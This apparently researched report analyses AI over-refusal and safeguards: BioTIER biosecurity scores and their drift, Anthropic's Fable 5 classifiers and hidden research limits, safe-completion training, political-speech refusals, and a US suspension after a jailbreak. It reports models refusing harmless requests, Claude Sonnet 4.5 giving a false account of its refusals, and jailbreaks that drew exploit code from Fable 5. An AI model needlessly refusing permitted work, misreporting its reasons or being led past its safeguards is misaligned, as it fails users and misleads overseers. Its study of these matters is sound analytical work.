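OR-Bench tested 32 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the same kind of prompt used in the earlier XSTest. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation in the OR-Bench results between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. It also cites FalseReject, a project in which training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making models less safe, so the correlation isn't inevitable.

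Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER at SecureBio to measure both kinds of error in biology. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts in three tiers:

- 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for practically everyone,
- 149 on research that has legitimate uses but could also be misused, which a model should answer only for verified researchers, and
- 144 on harmless biology, including questions deliberately close to dangerous topics.

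The refuse score is the share of the first 398 prompts that a model refuses, and the permit score is the share of the last 144 that it answers. The researchers sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply with only general information counted as a refusal.

Refuse scores in the original runs ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Permit scores varied much less, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models with the highest refuse scores, such as Sonnet 4.6, which answered only 76.3%.

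SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded", because the needless refusals clustered around questions close to dangerous topics. Professionals ask such questions more often than people who want help with homework, so these refusals affect them more. BioTIER also understates the effect on professionals, because refusing any of the 149 prompts meant for verified researchers improves a model's refuse score.

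The four strictest models refused harmless questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests, but answered most questions on one dangerous topic, which the researchers keep secret. That topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that each model wrongly answered. Drawing the boundary more accurately could reduce both errors.

### Scores that change after release

A model's scores can change considerably while its name stays the same. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, only Claude Opus 4.8 kept its refuse score. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Permit scores changed by at most about two points. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from the service around the model, while none had before, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter.

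SecureBio then began testing regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7 refused fewer dangerous prompts over time, falling from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. Both changes came from blocking by the service surrounding each model.

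The sum of the two scores minus 100 roughly measures how well a system separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones. This is 100 for perfect separation and zero for a system that refuses both kinds at the same rate.

| System and date of run in 2026 | Refuse score | Permit score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original run | 96.4% | 76.3% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 94.9% | 86–89% | 81–84 |
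| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% | 86–88 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% | 77–79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% | 56 |

Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused 43% of the harmless prompts, far more than Sonnet 4.6, which had been the worst of the 52 models in the original runs. The measure gives equal weight to refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, but a developer who fears a catastrophe will give more weight to answering harmful ones.

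This drift limits what anyone can claim about a model's robustness. A system card describes the safeguards around the time of release, and a later test describes them on the day it was run. If testers examine two models several weeks apart, an unannounced update can easily change the results by more than the difference they want to measure. They should give the test date along with the model's name, and report refusals of harmless requests from the same day. Otherwise a developer could tighten a filter before a safety test and loosen it after customers complain, and the safety result and the later refusal rate would both look like improvements.

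BioTIER also leaves out jailbreaks. The steady refuse score for Opus 5.5 shows that the looser safeguards still stopped plain dangerous requests, but disguised ones may now get through more often. In the bell-curve example, moving from the lowest threshold to the middle one lowers detection by four points for plain requests and 17 points for disguised ones.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifiers then reaches material inside this margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

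Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to a weaker model. The launch classifier flagged nearly all biology requests, including those from students, doctors, and patients trying to understand a lab result. A further classifier update in June 2026 increased the number of harmless coding requests that were flagged.

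Anthropic argues that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from everyone for several more weeks or months. It also points out that useful and dangerous biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The argument for an early release is reasonable, but people in biology bore most of the drawbacks while getting less of the benefit than people outside the field.

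For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied the same 85% figure to a narrower category, harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither account gives the share of harmless questions that the classifier still blocks. If it had been blocking 95% of them, for example, an 85% reduction would leave about 14%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to an Opus model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

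Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in computer security. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because it now let the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. That part of the expected reduction came from permitting more requests rather than from a more accurate classifier. Users benefit either way, but only a more accurate classifier would ease the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal.

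In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 responded to more attack attempts than Fable 5 and was easier to break. Looser safeguards with a smaller safety margin may explain both results, although Franco's newer attacking model may account for part of the difference.

### Whether capability eases the trade-off

BioTIER partly supports the capability view's prediction that better understanding reduces both kinds of error. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous prompts and answered at least about 98% of the harmless ones, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano refused 59.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered fewer of the harmless ones. But GPT-5 mini, which is larger than nano, refused only 46.9% of the dangerous prompts. Between generations, the share of dangerous prompts that OpenAI's models refused rose from 11–26% for the GPT-4 series to 47–73% for most of the GPT-5 series, with very little over-refusal.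 OpenAI changed its safety training over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to capability alone.

Capability may help more when developers use it in the classifier. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, so more powerful models could catch subtler problems. Running a second powerful model on every conversation would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of it by having the model that held the conversation assess it, since that model has already processed the text. They report that the assessments improve as Anthropic's models do.

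LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests models on a mix of legitimate research tasks and tasks that conceal a hazard. It found significant refusal rates on the legitimate tasks, and concluded that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology. A system may refuse a routine task because of a keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals, by contrast, came from the model's own reasoning, and it showed no loss of performance on LatchBio's other biology benchmarks. This is one of the better signs that a capable model can ease the trade-off between refusing hazardous requests and allowing harmless ones, though it comes from a single model.

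Greater capability can also lead a developer to block more requests, because wrongly allowing one could do more harm. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The low permit scores of Opus 5.5 are consistent with this, since Anthropic gave that model safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. A more capable model may therefore refuse more harmless requests even if it is better at telling them from harmful ones.

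### Partial answers

The partial answers that Gleave described can also replace some refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in reply to one question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

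Safe-completion training instead judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A full answer to a dangerous question might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because h is low. General guidance that leaves out the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, so the model learns to prefer it. Helpfulness includes suggesting a safe alternative or explaining a refusal well.

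OpenAI trained one model with refusals and an otherwise similar one with safe completions, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, on a scale from 1 to 4. The gain was more than one point for malicious prompts, because the model declined them more helpfully, but it was small for harmless and ambiguous ones, so people with harmless requests benefited little.

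On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model matched the other model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. On requests related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, with similar safety ratings.

The comparison was well controlled and the results are good, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and used ordinary user prompts rather than adaptive attacks. Someone might also be able to combine several safe partial answers into a dangerous one. Experts can also get less useful answers. When asked the innocent version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and recommended professional standards, so a licensed pyrotechnician would get less from it than from o3.

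### Fallback and verified access

How much fallback hurts the user depends on how much weaker the second model is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough estimate of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%. An intervention can do much more harm in the middle of a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. Users can at least see when a biology or security request falls back, whereas the limits on some AI research that Willison (2026) criticised at Fable 5's launch were hidden.

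Verified access reduces over-refusal for professionals by giving them a separate, looser threshold. Suppose identity and employment checks reduce the share of harmful requests in this group from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would then block about 1,300 harmless requests for every harmful one, instead of 13. Because blocking would stop so few harmful requests, the developer can justify permitting much more.

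Anthropic has two programmes of this kind, one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences. By the launch of Fable 5.1, it had worked with the US government to enrol the first life scientists to use Mythos 5.1, but only US organisations had access to the model. Anthropic said that other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, even if they qualified for its discounted plans for scientists.

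The evidence that verified access works is still limited. Anthropic's announcements describe enrolment but don't report how many legitimate applicants fail the checks or how many impostors pass them. Marshall and colleagues support verified access and designed BioTIER's middle tier around it, but they warn that people may share or fake credentials and that institutions differ in how well they supervise researchers. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend to do. An impostor or malicious insider with verified access would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user, so the developer still needs to monitor verified accounts.

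## Who should decide what a model will not say?

When users can easily get round a refusal, a badly drawn rule does limited damage. Someone whose harmless question a model refuses can reword it or borrow a jailbreak, and will often get an answer. Stronger safeguards close that way out for harmless and harmful requests alike. If a model refuses a share f of harmless requests, and a share w of the people affected find a way round, the share who go without an answer is

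f × (1 − w).

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests (f = 2%). If 60% of the people refused get round the refusal, 0.8% of harmless requests go unanswered. If a more robust safeguard lets only 5% of them get round it, 1.9% go unanswered. The more robust safeguard leaves more than twice as many people without help, even though the over-refusal rate is the same.

Jailbreaks are a poor remedy for bad rules because they favour people with time and technical skill, but they do limit the power of whoever writes the rules. Once few people can get round a rule, any mistake in it binds nearly everyone who relies on the model, so it matters more who writes the rules and who can correct them.

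### Grave harm and contested subjects

Most people agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon. The people at risk have no part in the conversation, the damage could be irreversible, and few innocent users need the details. Requests about politics, sex, medicine or history differ because the information is usually lawful, the person asking often bears most of any risk, and people disagree about whether answering does any harm.

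Models show a similar split. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, reports how 10 models from six companies handled political requests in March 2026. When the Board asked for text that justified or satirized violence against a leader or institution, the models refused 92% to 94% of the time. When it asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government, they refused 41% of the time, but that average combines models that almost always answered, such as Grok 4 Fast, with others that were reluctant, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Even the near-agreement on violence doesn't prove that the models refuse the right requests, since half of those requests were for a satirical poem.

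Some requests fall in between, such as a novelist's question about poisons. Somebody has to decide what counts as grave harm, and whoever decides has a reason to define it too broadly, because a restriction is much easier to defend if it appears to prevent a catastrophe.

### Leaving the choice to developers

A developer is responsible for its product and usually knows better than outsiders where the safeguards fail. It can correct a bad rule in days, which a legislature can't. Nobody expects a publisher to print every lawful manuscript. If companies set different rules, users can pick the model whose rules suit them.

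A company's freedom to refuse can also check state power. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors.

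US courts have given developers only partial support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. It left open whether the same applies when an algorithm only responds to users' behaviour. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling binds no other court. Developers may have a better claim to protection for their written refusal policies than for any particular output, because the policies look more like an editor's decisions.

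Those rules come in two forms. Usage policies list what customers may not do, and longer documents describe how the model should behave. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the usage policies of eight companies as they stood in September 2025. Anthropic's was fairly specific about contested speech. It listed types of hateful conduct and six kinds of misinformation, including false claims about health and misleading claims about laws. OpenAI's prohibited hate and misinformation without defining either.

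Anthropic's document on model behaviour leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority and works through many example requests. Under it, no topic is off limits in itself, and the model should by default treat contested questions objectively. The model may write persuasive political text for a general audience, but not text that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and leaves most other cases to the model's judgement. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. For doubtful requests, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly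 send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them.

Detailed rules make refusals easier to predict and dispute. Relying on judgement works better in cases that nobody foresaw, but users can't predict the outcome, and critics can't cite a rule when the decision is wrong. These drawbacks are acceptable for creative writing requests but more serious for political speech, where inconsistency can amount to favouring one side.

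The market argument for leaving the choice to developers, that users can switch models if they dislike the refusals, is weaker than it seems. A handful of companies make the leading models, and thousands of other products run on them. A person using a bank's chatbot or a writing app may not know which developer's refusal rules apply, or be able to switch to another model.

### What users can get answered

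People who emphasise users' rights base their case on the freedom to seek and receive information, which human rights law protects alongside the freedom to speak. Asking a question in private is also less dangerous than publishing the answer. Before the 2026 US elections, about one voter in five had asked a chatbot about elections or politics, according to a survey that The Future of Free Speech cites. If a few models answer a growing share of such questions, their refusals can narrow public debate even though every book and website remains available.

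A right to seek information is a good reason to measure what models refuse, though it does not obviously oblige a private company to supply that information, just as a printer does not have to accept every leaflet.

In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. In 24 of the prompts, it asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 it asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes, the origin of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The organization counted a reply as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments.

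| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

In this table, GPT-5 accepted four more prompts than Claude Sonnet 4, but gaps that small mean little because the researchers sent each prompt only once, in English. They also chose the subjects by consensus rather than by sampling from public debate. The large gaps are harder to dismiss, and they don't follow the models' general ability in any obvious way.

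Models with the same total can also refuse very different requests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each accepted 51 of the 64 prompts. GPT-5 explained the arguments for every position but declined to write some of the posts. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused five requests for arguments, and every such refusal by the two Chinese models concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or the status of Taiwan. For someone trying to understand a dispute, a model that won't explain a particular side is a more serious problem than the inconvenience of one that is cautious about all advocacy.

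Refusals on contested subjects had fallen since an earlier test in February 2024. Anthropic's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%, although the later test used a larger set of prompts. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI added their layered defences against weapons requests. Companies can evidently strengthen safeguards against grave harm while refusing less political speech, so work on those safeguards does not excuse a failure to reduce political refusals.

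The Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, five times each. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% about the second, even though the Board sent every request from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

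Refusal rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive group and 16% about the permissive one. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0% respectively, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing in either group. Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III, but none criticising Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand.

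The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Models may have absorbed local norms from their training data, or developers may have trained them to avoid content that could get someone arrested. The models refused flyers more often than poems, which fits a concern about users' safety. Taiwan complicates both explanations because it permits criticism of its leaders but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. If refusals had nothing to do with local law, a ranking that separated restrictive from permissive places at least this well would come up about once in 126 tries. The association is therefore probably real, but ten hand-picked places can't establish how widely it holds.

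### Limits set by governments

Legislatures and courts have the best claim to set limits when the risk falls on people other than the developer and the user, such as those an epidemic would kill. Neither the developer nor the user represents these people, but a legislature can hear from them, and a court can publicly review the legislature's decisions. A law also puts the same duty on a careful company and on a competitor that would rather avoid the expense.

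Political subjects are difficult because governments have an interest in the answers. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold core socialist values and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turns such requirements into a test. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

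This is a sensible way to measure a safeguard because, like BioTIER, it counts both kinds of error. The Chinese version is censorship because of the questions chosen for the first set.

The Measures cover services for the public in China, but a model can still refuse the same requests when it is used elsewhere. The Future of Free Speech tested Qwen3 through Google's cloud service and still got refusals on the subjects that Chinese law protects from debate. The match suggests that the rules shaped the model, though training on censored Chinese text could have a similar effect. DeepSeek's models did not stand out in the Oversight Board's test, where they refused 30% to 35% of requests about the restrictive countries, much like Llama 4 Maverick. That test averaged results over five countries, so it would miss a narrow sensitivity about China. It also ran the models on American companies' cloud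 services with the optional filters off, so it would miss anything that DeepSeek's own service adds.

The US government has tried to influence what language models say through its own purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy on factual questions and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy.

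Disclosure is the most defensible part of the order, because a hidden slant is objectionable whichever way it leans. The order's definition of neutrality is much harder to defend. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and includes systemic racism among that dogma's concepts. The Future of Free Speech listed the existence of systemic racism in the United States as an open controversy, so the government is taking a side in a live dispute when it classifies one answer as ideology.

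The order remains in force, but agencies word its requirements differently. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them instructions in December 2025, and the Department of Energy issued its own in May 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, softened its contract clause after companies complained. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the revised clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

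A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that treats compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. The memo included templates that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration's clause gives contractors seven days to report any material change that makes outputs more biased or weakens safety guardrails. This requirement would be useful well beyond government, because ordinary customers usually get no such warning and the BioTIER results show that a model's refusals can change a great deal within a week.

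A July 2026 proposal from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would go further than purchasing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use its powers against unfair or deceptive practices when a company steers its outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that this would violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) rejected the idea that a model's outputs are neutral and reliable until somebody interferes with them. They have a point, because training always involves choices about which answers to reward, so there is no untouched output for a regulator to restore.

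Americans seem wary of both companies and the state. In a poll by FIRE (2026), a free speech advocacy group, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation of it.

### Letting users choose above a common floor

Disagreement about what a model should refuse would matter less if people could set their own limits. A nurse may want blunt answers about drug doses, while a parent may want them blocked on a child's account. A short list of refusals would apply to everyone, and users would control the rest. This arrangement respects adults who disagree and avoids asking one company or government to settle questions about sex or religion for the whole world.

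Customers can already adjust some limits on what a model will say. The cloud services in the Oversight Board's study let customers switch off an extra layer of content filters, and the Board did so. The models still refused many of its requests, because customers can't switch off refusals that are trained into a model. Whether a limit is adjustable therefore depends on whether the developer puts it in a filter or in the model's training.

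User control works poorly when the harm falls on someone else. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, filed a formal complaint over online abuse linked to Grok, according to a report that The Future of Free Speech lists. No setting on her own account would have helped her. Most people also never change the defaults, so whoever sets them still has most of the influence. Somebody also has to define the floor, which is a smaller version of the original question, but a more manageable one because agreement is wider and legislatures have a stronger claim to answer it.

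### The human rights test

International law offers a way to judge a restriction, whoever imposes it. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, a state may limit expression only if the limit passes three tests. The first is legality, which means that a public rule must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The second is a legitimate aim. The treaty accepts only a few, namely national security, public order, public health, public morals, and protecting other people's rights or reputations. The third is necessity and proportionality, which means that the limit must achieve its aim, restrict no more than it needs to, and do enough good to justify the harm it causes.

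The treaty binds the states that agreed to it. Companies are not parties to it, and unlike states, they have expressive freedoms of their own. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect human rights but are not legally binding. The Future of Free Speech therefore accepts a detailed public policy in place of a law when it applies the test to developers. It also concedes that nobody knows exactly how the standard applies to chatbots, since a private conversation is unlike a public post.

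The test separates these cases fairly well, even though it applies only as an analogy. Refusing to help with a biological weapon clearly has a legitimate aim. Fable 5's very broad launch classifier for biology had the same aim, but it is harder to defend as proportionate, given that Anthropic narrowed it considerably two months later. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand and cited Thai law against insulting the monarchy. That refusal fails the requirement of a legitimate aim, because UN human rights experts consider such laws incompatible with the treaty, and the request didn't come from Thailand.

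Company policies did badly on the first two tests in 2025. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech and misinformation, but none of the seven clearly stated the aim of those rules. The eighth, xAI, had no such rules. The aims may well be legitimate, but users can't judge whether a restriction is proportionate without knowing its purpose. Irene Khan, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, also sees a practical reason to adopt the standard, because it helps companies resist governments that want lawful speech removed.

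### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post omitted another safeguard, which was described in the 319-page system card. This safeguard applied to work on frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining or designing specialised chips.

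Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, including "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal signals, or slightly retraining it. The company feared speeding up rivals who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

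*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share is small, but the affected requests would come mostly from one profession, and its members had no way to know which of their answers Anthropic had weakened. A researcher who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame their own idea or publish a result that depends on that answer.

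Some critics objected to the policy's purpose as well as its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported people who call AI safety a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did in the other fields.

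Anthropic apologised the next day and said flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that it had originally hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly, but called its decision "the wrong tradeoff".

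A hidden safeguard does give an adaptive attacker less feedback, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But Anthropic had already disclosed the limits in the system card, where any rival could read about them, and a well-funded rival could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's. The secrecy was probably more likely to mislead ordinary researchers than to stop the developers Anthropic worried about. It also conflicted with Anthropic's constitution, which forbids Claude from giving a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise.

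The restriction itself stayed, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Its justification also broadened. The system card cites the pace of AI development and the lack of safeguards elsewhere. In a later statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company added national security, saying the limits keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. These aims would support different rules. Concern about foreign chipmakers wouldn't justify restricting an American university, and concern about the pace of AI would also apply to Anthropic's own research. Without one settled aim, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is broader than necessary.

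### Notice, explanation and appeal

The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about notice, which means telling users when a safeguard has changed their answer. Explanation means also telling them which rule applied, and appeal gives someone the power to reverse the decision. A company can give notice without explaining the decision, or explain it without allowing an appeal.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a notice in Anthropic's apps that names the model that handled the request. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a reason and a category for each refusal, and can choose whether to send the request to another model. Neither the card's account of these safeguards nor Anthropic's apology offers a way to contest a decision.

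A model's own explanation of its refusal is often false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the Oversight Board that it could not make protest flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", although it had written every flyer requested about Trump. A company can explain a classifier's refusal more reliably, because it can record which classifier blocked the request and what that classifier was built to detect, whereas a trained refusal leaves no such record. The shift from trained refusals to classifiers could therefore make refusals easier to explain as well as harder to defeat.

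Fully explaining a refusal would also help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute had that kind of information when it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. For weapons requests, naming the category but withholding the score and the exact trigger is a sensible compromise. This is harder to justify for political speech, where a successful evasion does little damage. When a model refuses political speech, the Oversight Board wants companies to say whether a law, company policy or government pressure caused the refusal, and which country is involved.

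Appeal is the hardest to provide, because a popular model refuses far more requests than people could review. Verified access helps some professionals but doesn't correct mistakes. A company could instead review a sample of disputed refusals and change the rule when the same error recurs. Meta already accepts binding decisions from the Oversight Board on individual posts, so an AI developer could accept outside review too. Reviewers would need a clear rule to check each refusal against, so a policy that bans "misinformation" would have to define it.

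## When a government suspended a model over a jailbreak

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order in response to one reported jailbreak, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off for nearly three weeks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, the order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

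### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Only a small group of partners got Mythos 5, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had earlier called too dangerous to release broadly.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and was deliberately designed without a licensing requirement.

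Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then got past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The White House soon learned of the finding.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick gave no reason, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled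 both models for all users that night. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's fullest public account the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials also say that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

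Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. A person close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only asking Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In both accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials first asked. They differ on whether officials had shown the company anything specific to fix and on how much the bypass unlocked.

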